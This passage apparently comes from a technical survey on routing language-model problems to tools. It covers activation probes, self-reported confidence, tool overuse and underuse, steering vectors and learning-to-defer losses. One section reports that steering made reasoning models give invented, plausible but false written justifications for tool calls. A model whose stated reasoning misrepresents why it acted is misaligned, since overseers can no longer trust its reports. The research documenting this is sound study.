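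| Signal | Low cutoff | Middle cutoff | High cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% (0.76) | 88.5% (0.58) | 84.8% (0.46) |
| Self-report | 87.1% (0.76) | 85.5% (0.62) | 81.4% (0.50) |
| First-token probability | 85.6% (0.76) | 82.9% (0.60) | 78.4% (0.45) |
| Stated confidence | 89.5% (1.03) | 89.5% (1.03) | 82.4% (0.52) |

At equal numbers of calls, the probe was about three points more accurate than self-report and about five more than first-token probability. Stated confidence produced so many tied scores that different cutoffs gave the same result, and no cutoff would have produced 0.75 calls per task. At a higher cutoff, the probe made the fewest calls of all but was the least accurate.

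The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 900 labelled tasks of the same types as the test tasks, while the other signals had no training. It also needs access to the model's activations, so a graded self-report may be the best low-compute option for a closed model.

First-token probability may also work better when the model is told to answer in one word. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, asked Llama models factual questions this way and used the probabilities of the most likely first tokens to measure confidence. On one set of questions, where training and test questions came from different subject areas, this method had an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.70 for a probe. Without the one-word instruction, its AUROC was 0.60.

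### Self-knowledge or the visible size of the problem

The hard tasks in When2Tool can often be recognized by surface features, such as twelve-digit numbers, invented names like "Taskforce Nimbus-73", or hash functions with "custom" in their names. A probe could reach a high AUROC by detecting these features, much as SATzilla counts constraints, without picking up anything about the model's own abilities.

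Unaided, Qwen3-14B solved 77.9% of the easy tasks, 58.1% of the medium ones and 15.2% of the hard ones. A score that predicted failure from the difficulty level alone would have an AUROC of about 0.78, counting ties between tasks of the same level as half. The probe's AUROC was 0.96, so it was using more than the level.

Its scores within a single level support this but are lower at medium difficulty, where they range from 0.83 to 0.91. The models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on these tasks, and this is where a router most needs help. Even a good score within a level is not conclusive, because the probe can still be detecting the type of task. If a model usually fails at medium-level hashes and usually succeeds at medium-level date questions, telling the two apart is enough to predict most of its failures.

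Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on three of the five environments in each category and tested it on all five. It worked nearly as well as the original, but this is a mild test, since most of the test environments were familiar and the new ones had the same three levels. They trained another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a threshold of 0.7, it gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, while the original probe gave 84.8% with slightly fewer calls. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not rule out surface cues.

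The most demanding test was to apply the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B, without retraining, to six established sets of factual questions. These sets have no artificial difficulty levels, and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to between 0.67 and 0.80. Probes trained on each set's questions did only slightly better on average, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.84. Part of the signal therefore carries over to real questions, but it is weaker there than the When2Tool benchmark figures suggest.

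Seo and colleagues measured how well one can predict from the question alone whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. They trained a classifier on representations of the questions from a separate language model with only 22.7 million parameters, too small to store much knowledge. The classifier had no access to Llama, but its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of factual questions. Some cues are simple. A question with two possible answers is easier to guess than an open one, and a model that is weak in history will fail many history questions.

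On ParaRel, where the outside classifier had an AUROC of 0.83, a probe on Llama's own activations reached 0.89. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested on different subject areas, the classifier fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. The probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13, but the probe also became less useful. This is reasonable evidence that activations contain some information about the particular model, although the difference between two AUROCs is only a rough measure of how much.

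Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same pattern with an even simpler probe. They averaged a model's activations for trivia questions it went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted the second average from the first to obtain a direction w. The score of a new question with activations h is

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far the new question lies towards the "correct" side.

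On trivia, a classifier that saw only the text of the question did slightly better than this probe for five of the six models. On simple sums, the text classifier's AUROC dropped to between 0.34 and 0.53, while the probe, still trained only on trivia, scored between 0.78 and 0.86. But on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, the same probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Training on each dataset's own questions gave decent results, so the difficulty was in transferring from one dataset to another. A builder can't assume that a probe trained on trivia will detect calculation errors.

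Longer reasoning also weakens the signal. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that raising reasoning effort from low to high in the open model GPT-OSS-20B increased its success rate on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the AUROC of a linear probe from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.76. One plausible reason for the drop is that the outcome of a long attempt depends on choices the model has not yet made when the probe takes its reading.

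The same paper tested probes on about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes recovered the ranking of problems by human difficulty (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than the ranking by the model's own success (0.40 to 0.64). *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are (2025)* found a similar gap between human ratings and ratings based on language models' attempts, though on different sets of problems. Much of what probes detect may therefore be how hard a problem looks to people. Still, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

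Simple baselines sometimes predict a model's success better than a linear probe does. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, question length predicted the success of Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the probe. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 on coding problems, a formula based on word counts scored 0.83 and the probe scored 0.81.

A router can use any signal that predicts failure, whether or not it reflects the model's self-knowledge. If the number of digits in a problem predicts failure, the router should count digits, which takes less compute than a probe and works with closed models. But a surface cue such as "mentions a hash" may stop predicting failure when the mix of problems changes. Before trusting a probe, a builder should therefore train a small classifier on the question text alone and compare the two on a kind of problem that neither has seen.

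An attack is an extreme case of such a change. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions? (2026)* trained probes on agents working normally and tested them on 96 groups of tasks, including some in which an attacker interfered. The probes did not consistently beat token probabilities or agreement among samples. Under one type of attack on Qwen2.5-14B, all the simpler scores beat the probes.

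The company with 10,000 problems would need a router with an AUROC of about 0.965 to catch 90% of the failures while handing over only 10% of the other problems, assuming the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width. That is slightly above the best result on When2Tool's single-step tasks. Under the same assumption, a router with an AUROC of 0.80 could still catch 90% of the failures, but it would hand over 54% of the other problems, making about 5,700 calls instead of 1,800. If misstatements are spread evenly, this would lead to about 215 errors, slightly more than the 200 from always calling the tool, but it would still save about 4,300 calls.

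Results from working agents are closer to this second case. *Beyond the Black Box (2026)* tested whether a probe on GPT-OSS's activations could detect when a step needs a tool, using 1,993 steps from agents' tasks. The probe flagged 74% of the steps that needed a tool and 23% of those that didn't.

### How often frontier models guess

Outsiders can't probe the internals of the leading closed models, but they can count how often these models decline to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that allows a model to decline. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. It measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it lacks the right answer. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 24 incorrectly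 and declines 16, its rate is 24/40, or 60%.

The leading models differ widely on this measure. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate can also change a lot between a model and its successor. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

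A low rate doesn't by itself show that a model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In a September snapshot by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Declining too often can also lower the rate. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines 38, for a rate of 5%. If it also declined 20 of the questions it had gotten right, its rate would fall to about 3%, but a router that relied on its refusals would make 20 needless calls. A builder has to check accuracy as well, and ideally make the model answer the questions it declined.

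The measure also concerns a different kind of failure from those a calculator or solver fixes. When a model can't recall someone's year of birth, it lacks the information from the start, and the name may be unfamiliar too. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions to which models replied "I don't know" were at the far "incorrect" end of their probe's scale before the model began to answer.

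In a long calculation, by contrast, the model may know every rule it needs and still make a mistake at the thirtieth step. If each of 50 steps is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the whole calculation comes out right only about 60% of the time. To foresee this, the model would have to estimate the number of steps and its own error rate, because it isn't missing any knowledge whose absence it could notice. How often a model guesses on factual questions is therefore weak evidence about whether it would hand arithmetic to a tool. A model that rarely guesses might still try to work out a hard determinant itself.

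### Benchmarks of self-awareness in agents

Other benchmarks test the decision to use a tool more directly. An early one, *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), gave models questions that nobody could answer without a tool, such as requests for live data. The models could answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing details or admit that they were unable to answer. Most of the open models rarely chose the last option. When the prompt offered no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still preferred to call an invented one 67% of the time.

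Newer models rarely fail to recognise that they need live data. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks (310 required tools, 398 required none and 368 were a mixture). In one run, the model listed the tools it would need without doing the task. In another, it worked freely, and the researchers recorded the tools it used. They scored each list X against the correct list T by the overlap |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|, which is 1 if the lists match and 0 if they share nothing.

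On the tasks that required tools, every leading model's list scored above 96%, but a model that always asks for the obvious tool would do as well. The 398 tasks that required no tools, such as translating or summarising a text, are more informative. A model scores 0 on one of these tasks if it names any tool, so its average is the share of tasks for which it named none. That average was 94% for GPT-5, 68% for GPT-5.5, 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning and 37% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the models worked freely, GPT-5.5 avoided tools on only 33% of these tasks and Claude on 14%.

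A model can overuse tools and still have a high success rate. Alibaba's Qwen3-max completed 96% of the tasks that required no tool, but named a tool on all but 13% of them. However, Li and colleagues decided which tasks required tools from the type of task, and didn't check whether each model could do the tasks unaided. If a model used a tool for a translation it would otherwise have got wrong, the benchmark would count that as overuse. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model's tool use matches a general view of what tools are for, which is related to, but different from, whether the model needs one.

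Long tasks make self-assessment even harder, because early mistakes affect later steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the confidence that four models stated while working as agents for up to 50 steps. That confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. Anyone building a router that relies on stated confidence in long tasks should check the signal separately at early and late steps.

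## Turning the signal into a tool call

A router outside the model can act on a signal directly, but when the model does its own routing, the signal has to change how the reply begins. A model calls a tool by writing a special marker, and it normally does so when that marker is more probable than any other opening. The activations may contain good evidence that the unaided answer would be wrong, but the later computation that sets these probabilities may make little use of it.

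### The gap between need and action

Cheng, Fan and colleagues measured this gap in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems, from 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers, and on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Each model first answered every problem ten times without tools. If any of the ten answers was wrong, the problem counted as needing a tool for that model. The researchers then offered a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for the factual questions, and recorded whether the model called it. They counted both overuse and underuse as mismatches.

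Their counts also show how often each model called the tool when it needed it and when it didn't.

| Model | Arithmetic: called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch | TruthfulQA: called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
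| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

In seven of the eight cases, the model called the tool more often when it needed it, so need and action are related. But the relation is weak, and Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator less on the problems it needed help with. In seven of the eight cases, never calling the tool would have produced fewer mismatches than the model's own choices did. (This comparison counts overuse and underuse as equally bad, which they rarely are.)

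Suppose the model at the company with 10,000 problems decided for itself when to call the tool, at Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic rates. It would make about 1,530 calls, not far from the selective router's 1,800, but it would not call the tool for 742 of the 1,000 problems it fails on its own. If misstatements are spread evenly, the company would get about 770 wrong answers, compared with 136 from the selective router.

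Part of the mismatch comes from the strict definition of need. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. If the overhead of a call equals 5% of the value of a right answer, the router should leave that problem to the model, so what counts as underuse here is sometimes the better choice. The share of arithmetic problems that count as needing a tool also rises with the number of runs, from 26.2% with five to 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen, averaged over the four models. Most of the overuse would remain under a stricter or looser definition, though. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 1,526 problems that it had solved in all ten runs.

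### Separate probes for need and action

Cheng and colleagues then trained two kinds of probe on the same activations. Need probes predicted whether the model needed the tool, and action probes predicted whether the model would call it. The action probes worked well at most layers on both tasks. The need probes worked well on arithmetic but less well on TruthfulQA, where a question's wording is a poor guide to its difficulty.

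The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the activations. The usual way to compare two directions is their cosine similarity,

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In some middle layers of the Qwen models, the directions for need and action partly lined up on arithmetic. In the last layers at the final token of the prompt, where the model chooses how to begin, they were close to right angles. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, with similarities of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA at the last layer.

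A right angle between the need probe and the action probe doesn't prove that tool calls don't depend on need. Suppose two numbers in the activations nearly always rise and fall together. If the need probe uses only the first and the action probe uses only the second, the probes are at right angles, but their predictions nearly always agree. The call rates in the table are more direct evidence that the link between need and tool calls is weak.

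To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues compared whether the model needed the tool on each problem, what the need probe predicted, and what the model did. In most mismatches, the probe's prediction was right and the model's action was wrong, which they call a "knowing-doing gap". The probe was very confident in many of these mismatches, so they weren't just borderline cases.

The researchers also used the need probe to control tool calls. When the probe predicted need, the software forced the model to begin a call, and otherwise it blocked the call. On problems held back from training, this reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatch from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures fell from 37.8% to 14.8% and from 28.7% to 15.9%. Because the software overrides the model in both directions, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. Mismatch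 measures disagreement with the need labels, so these results don't show how many more final answers were right.

Making the model write down whether it needs a tool before it acts is easier but works badly. When Qwen3-8B first had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it needed the calculator, its later action contradicted that answer on only 2% of the arithmetic problems. But the answers were a poor guide to whether a model needed the tool. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question and never searched, although it had failed at least one of its ten attempts on 28% of those questions.

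### What drives the call

If need has only a weak effect on the decision, something else must have a strong one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that changing one verb in the request can change the decision. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B programming tasks and a tool for writing files. The model often called the tool when asked to "write" a function, but often replied in text when asked to "discuss" one. They collected 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb but led to opposite decisions.

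They located the verb's effect with *activation patching*, which tests whether the activations at a particular place in the model control an outcome:

1. Run the model on the "write" prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the "discuss" prompt, but at one layer and one position in the text, replace the activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the model finish its computation and see whether the reply now begins with a tool call.
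4. Repeat this for other layers and positions.

In the early layers, the patch had its effect at the verb. By layer 24 of 36, the effect had moved to the last position in the prompt, and patching there produced a tool call on every "discuss"-type prompt in the test set.

Gong and colleagues then averaged the difference between the two sets of activations at that point over 300 training pairs to get a single vector. Adding this vector to the activations for "discuss"-type prompts made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from the activations for "write"-type prompts stopped every call. An intervention like this is better evidence of a cause than a probe is, because the prompt stays the same while the behaviour changes.

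The researchers had selected the pairs because the verb changed the decision, so it was important to test the vector elsewhere.

| Setting | Text replies that became calls when they added the vector | Calls that stopped when they subtracted it |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Long telecom conversations with 16 to 43 tools | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests with no explicit action verb | not tested | 93.1% |

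In the telecom conversations, a random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of the decisions. For search, databases and email, the researchers adjusted the vector's length for each domain but kept its direction. The method also worked in six other models, each with its own vector, though less reliably in some. In Granite-3.3-8B, subtracting the vector stopped only 35.5% of the calls on requests without an action verb.

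Choosing which tool to call is partly separate from deciding whether to call one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the difference between two tools' average activations switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of test pairs, depending on the model.

### A default of calling

The prompt also sets how likely a call is before the verb has any effect. A typical tool-use prompt includes general instructions, a description of each tool, and a template for writing a call. Gong and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would begin with a call. Their neutral requests used verbs such as "handle" or "consider", and their analysis requests used verbs such as "discuss".

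| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 85% | 0.4% |
| No tool description | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |
| No format template | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The template therefore gives the model a strong default of calling the tool, and the tool description makes the model more responsive to how the request is worded. The default applies only when there is a task, since greetings, empty messages and unrelated questions didn't lead to calls.

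Verbs like "discuss" seem to work mainly by suppressing this default. Gong and colleagues used a second network to split part of the model's computation into about 655,000 simpler components, and found that analysis requests activated components that suppressed calling. Switching off five of these raised the call rate on analysis requests from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off randomly chosen suppressing components from the same layers resulted in a rate of 2.5%.

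The effect of a verb depends on the tools available. When Qwen3-8B had a tool for writing files, it made a call on 4% of requests to "review" something. When it had a tool for submitting reviews instead, it made a call on all of them. For "write", the call rate was 100% with the file-writing tool and 34% with the review tool. The model's decision depends heavily on whether the request asks for something that the tool does. Deciding this way is often reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the model would fail without the tool. A builder who leaves routing to the model should test the same problems with several wordings, because a model that called the tool based on need would make the same decision each time.

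### Whether reasoning changes the decision

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, which could give them a chance to assess whether they need a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether they decide earlier. They trained probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether the model would call a tool before it had written any reasoning. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 on both benchmarks for both models. It dropped early in the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

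The researchers also pushed the activations towards or away from a call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the reasoning models' decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool was for setting the volume. Without the push, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With the push, it reasoned that setting the volume was "the correct action" and set it to 100. On one benchmark, two judge models agreed on how the reasoning had changed in 58 cases where the push made Qwen3-4B add a call. They found invented facts or assumptions in 53 of those cases. Written reasoning can therefore give a plausible but false account of why a model called a tool.

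High early predictability doesn't always mean that the model has already decided. Some of the prompts in these benchmarks offered no suitable tool, so the prompt alone may have predicted much of the decision. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can choose not to act, compared its probes with a baseline that used only the text of the prompt. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes were still little better than this baseline, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 against 0.63. At the end of the reasoning, their AUROC was 0.976, but by then a probe may only be detecting the conclusion the model has just written. The point at which a model settles on an action probably depends on the task, so a builder should measure it for the task at hand.

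### Do models already know?

A probe trained on outcomes can show that a model's activations contain information about whether it needs a tool, but not that the model uses this information or believes it will fail. The claim that models "already know" when to call a tool rests on such probes, including those of Sun and colleagues, which predicted need well on their benchmark.

A program that counts digits could replace the need probe in the analysis by Cheng and colleagues. If the program predicted failure equally well, most mismatches would again be cases where the prediction was right and the action wrong. That would not show that the model knew it needed help, because the knowledge would be in the program.

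In Qwen3-8B, information about the type of request appears many layers before it affects whether the model calls a tool. A probe at the last position of the prompt could distinguish "write"-type from "discuss"-type requests by layer 1, with an AUROC above 0.9. However, the difference between the two types along the direction that controls calls stayed near zero through the first fifteen layers and rose sharply only in layers 20 to 23.

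Changing a model's activations can test whether the model uses the information in them. Cheng and colleagues pushed activations along the action probe's direction and corrected between 66% and 100% of the mismatches they tried it on. They did not do the same with the need probe because, they argue, no output faithfully shows what the model has internally recognised, and they describe that probe's results as correlational. The experiment would still be informative. If pushing along the need direction changed how often the model called the tool, that would be evidence that the decision depends on that direction.

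The best defense of the claim that models already know when they need a tool comes from *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found a direction for tool calling by comparing a model's activations on prompts where a call was likely with those where it was unlikely. Without steering, Qwen3-4B almost never searched on a set of obscure factual questions, although it answered only 29% of them correctly. Its tendency to call was also about the same for obscure and popular subjects. When the researchers shifted the activations along this direction by the same amount for every question, the new searches went mainly to questions about obscure subjects, which the model was least likely to answer correctly without searching.

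The push was the same for every question, so the difference must come from the questions' own activations. Information related to need therefore reaches the decision, but a general bias against calling the tool can hide it. In terms of the earlier distinction, the model may rank questions usefully but have a badly placed threshold.

This reply is limited because obscurity only approximates the need to search, and an unfamiliar name is visible in the question. The push raised accuracy from 29% to 56%, but the model made about 1.1 searches per question. The test questions came from the least popular tenth of the set, where searching every time is close to the right policy. The gain is therefore evidence that the model had searched too little, but not that it chose its searches well.

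In a second experiment, Chen, Siu and colleagues set the activations' component along the direction to the same fixed value for every question, which erased the differences between questions along it. On Qwen3-4B, this never raised the call rate above 16%, whereas adding the same amount to each question's existing value raised it to 82%. The researchers suggest that the differences between questions matter to the decision. On Gemma-4-E4B, however, the fixed value was enough to produce a call every time.

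On balance, the evidence supports the claim that a model's activations contain useful information about whether it needs the tool, and that some of this information affects whether it calls the tool. This is weaker than the claim that models "already know" when they need one. The right repair also depends on whether the fault is in the model's threshold for calling or in its ranking of problems by need. To find out, a builder can make the model more likely to call in general, through the prompt or by steering the activations, and see which problems get the new calls. If most are problems the model fails unaided, the threshold was the main fault. If the new calls are spread evenly across problems, the ranking is at fault, and the builder needs a separate router that can force or block the call.

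### Code or text in larger models

Most of these experiments used open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. The evidence about the leading closed models comes only from their behaviour.

An early version of the problem was choosing between working in text and writing a program. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) studied OpenAI's GPT-4o with Code Interpreter, which runs the code a model writes. GPT-4o multiplied short numbers in text and very long ones with code, and got both right. For numbers of intermediate length, it often stayed with text and made mistakes. The weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini switched to code earlier and got every product right. In Game 24, where the player combines given numbers to make 24, GPT-4o always worked in text, while the two weaker models mostly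 used code and did better. The researchers attribute these results to overconfidence in the stronger model.

Requiring code helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Compared with answering only in text, it raised GPT-4o's score on multiplication from 38% to 100% but lowered its score on questions about dates from 88% to 64%. On Game 24, the score fell from 23% to 5% because the model often wrote code that checked a guess instead of searching the combinations. A different prompt that encouraged code brought the score to 88%. The researchers also had models rate their confidence in text and in code, then use the one they rated higher. This raised GPT-4o's average score relative to other methods from 80.6 to 86.9, but lowered the average across all six models from 72.8 to 69.4.

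Later work found that training helps much more than access to the tool does. In *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an open 14-billion-parameter model solved 44.1% of a varied set of reasoning and planning problems in text and 44.4% when it was free to use code. After training, it solved 72.4%, slightly more than the 70.9% solved by GPT-4o with Code Interpreter. The training taught the model both when to write code and how to write it better, so better choices about when to use code account for only part of the gain. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) reports that standard models with code execution and a few examples matched or beat models trained for long reasoning. As models get better at using code, they lose more by staying with text when code would work.

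There is less evidence about frontier models. *R1-Code-Interpreter* includes an example of GPT-5 failing to use Code Interpreter on a task, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. The more systematic tests by Li and colleagues, described earlier, found the opposite error. On tasks that required no tools, GPT-5.5 used them about twice as often as it had listed them. Its actions clearly differ from its stated judgement, but this doesn't show whether its activations contain a better signal that it fails to use when deciding. OpenAI could find out by repeating the experiment of Cheng and colleagues on its own model, which would require ten unaided runs per problem, one run with the tool available, and two linear probes.

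## Training a rule for deferral

A separate router must learn from labelled problems when to force a tool call and when to block one. Machine-learning researchers study this task as *learning to defer*, usually with a human expert instead of a tool, such as a radiologist who reads the X-rays that a program passes on. The system has a *predictor*, which can answer every case, and a *rejector*, which decides whether to use the predictor's answer or pass the case to the expert. For the company with 10,000 problems, the predictor is the language model, the expert is the tool together with the formulation step, and the rejector is the router.

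Research on deferral began with programs that could decline to answer. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and refusals in papers of 1957 and 1970. In the simplest version, every refusal carries the same penalty. In learning to defer, the program instead hands the problem to an expert who can also be wrong, so the penalty is no longer fixed.

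A builder can train the predictor and rejector together, or train the predictor first and then the rejector. Joint training lets the predictor neglect cases that the expert handles well. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tested this on artificial data with two groups of cases. The expert judged one group as well as possible, and the predictor was limited to a linear boundary, which was too simple to fit both. Over 200 trials, joint training was 6.4 points more accurate on average than separate training. The gain is likely to be smaller for a large language model, which has spare capacity, and a company that rents a closed model can train only the rejector.

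### The deferral loss and its best rule

A *loss* is a penalty that training tries to reduce. Mozannar and Sontag's deferral loss, with a cost for each call added, is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + (1{m ≠ y} + c) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here y is the right answer to problem x, h(x) is the predictor's answer and m is the expert's. r(x) is the rejector's decision, 0 to keep the problem and 1 to hand it to the expert. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. c is the cost of a call as a fraction of the value of a right answer, and E averages over the problems that arrive.

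As before, p(x) is the chance that the unaided answer is right, and q(x) is the chance that the tool route gives a right answer. Keeping x has an expected loss of 1 − p(x), and handing it over has an expected loss of 1 − q(x) + c. The rejector chooses separately for each problem, so the average loss is lowest when it always takes the option with the smaller expected loss. It should therefore hand x over when q(x) − p(x) > c. This is the earlier threshold rule for a single call, and it is now the target of training. If the tool route is always right, q(x) is 1 and the rule becomes 1 − p(x) > c, known as Chow's rule, so the router needs only the model's own probability of failure. That probability is also enough for an imperfect tool if q is the same for every problem, but the threshold rises to c + 1 − q.

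A rule for deferring to a human expert is harder to train, because q then depends on the case and even on the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rejector for such an expert has to learn where and when the expert fails, as well as where the predictor does. Mozannar and Sontag's bound on the error of a jointly trained predictor and rejector has extra terms for the expert's mistakes, and these terms are zero if the expert makes none.

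### How formulation errors bring the difficulty back

A verified tool can lose this advantage if the model misstates some kinds of problem more often than others. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared GPT-4o's unaided reasoning with a route in which it wrote a program for a solver. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the solver route raised accuracy from 28.2% to 71.7%. On questions about whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts, it lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 27.4%. Those questions rely on everyday knowledge that the text leaves unstated, and the model's programs often left it out too. (The puzzle prompt included a worked example and the other didn't, so the contrast is partly due to the prompts.)

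Suppose the model, working unaided, has a 60% chance of solving a puzzle and a 60% chance of answering a question about facts. If the solver route succeeds at its average rate for each type, using it raises the chance of success by about 12 percentage points on the puzzle and lowers it by about 33 on the question. With c at 5%, the router should hand over only the puzzle, but Chow's rule would hand over both. The builder therefore has to estimate q for each type of problem, or improve formulation until q hardly varies.

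### Why training uses a substitute loss

Neural networks learn through small changes to their weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss counts mistakes, and a tiny change in the weights usually alters no decision. The loss is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps where a decision changes, so training has no slope to follow.

Searching for the best pair directly is also hard. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied yes-or-no problems for which some linear predictor and linear rejector together make no mistakes. Even when such a pair exists, no fast algorithm can always find one that does noticeably better than coin flips, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. Without deferral, a perfect linear predictor is easy to find if one exists. Deferral makes the problem hard because the algorithm must divide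 the cases between predictor and expert while also learning the predictor's share. The paper gives an exact method that passes the whole training problem to an optimisation solver, but it works only for data sets of moderate size.

Most builders therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function whose lowest point should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives every answer a share, with all the shares adding up to 1, and the loss on a training case is

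−log(share of the right answer) − 1{m = y} · log(share of "defer").

If answer i is right with probability ηᵢ and the expert is right with probability q, the loss is lowest when answer i's share is ηᵢ/(1 + q) and the share of "defer" is q/(1 + q). For example, if the best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance, the shares are 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47. The system therefore defers, which is the best choice when calling the expert carries no penalty.

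Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on small photographs from ten categories, with a simulated human whose answers came from real annotators' labels and were right 95.2% of the time. They had human labels for only 5,000 training images, so they trained a model to predict where the human would err on the rest. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time. They compared it with a baseline that trained separate models of the classifier's and the human's reliability and chose the more confident one. The baseline was right 95.1% of the time, no better than the human alone.

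The better system kept only 52% of the images, though, while the baseline kept 79%. The test had no penalty for deferring. With a penalty of 5% of a right answer per deferral, the baseline would have scored slightly higher, with a net 94.1 against 93.9. A rule trained with that penalty in its loss would have deferred less, so a builder should include a realistic penalty for each call in the training loss from the start.

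### What consistency guarantees promise

Theorists judge a surrogate loss by whether minimising it also minimises the deferral loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define three forms of this guarantee, where H is the class of rules that the builder's network can represent:

- *Bayes-consistency*: as the surrogate loss approaches the lowest value that any function at all could reach, the deferral loss approaches its own lowest value.
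- *Realizable H-consistency*: if some rule in H makes no errors, then the rule in H with the lowest surrogate loss makes none either.
- *An H-consistency bound*: a formula that limits how far a rule's deferral loss is above the best in H, given how far its surrogate loss is above the best (with a correction for the limits of H).

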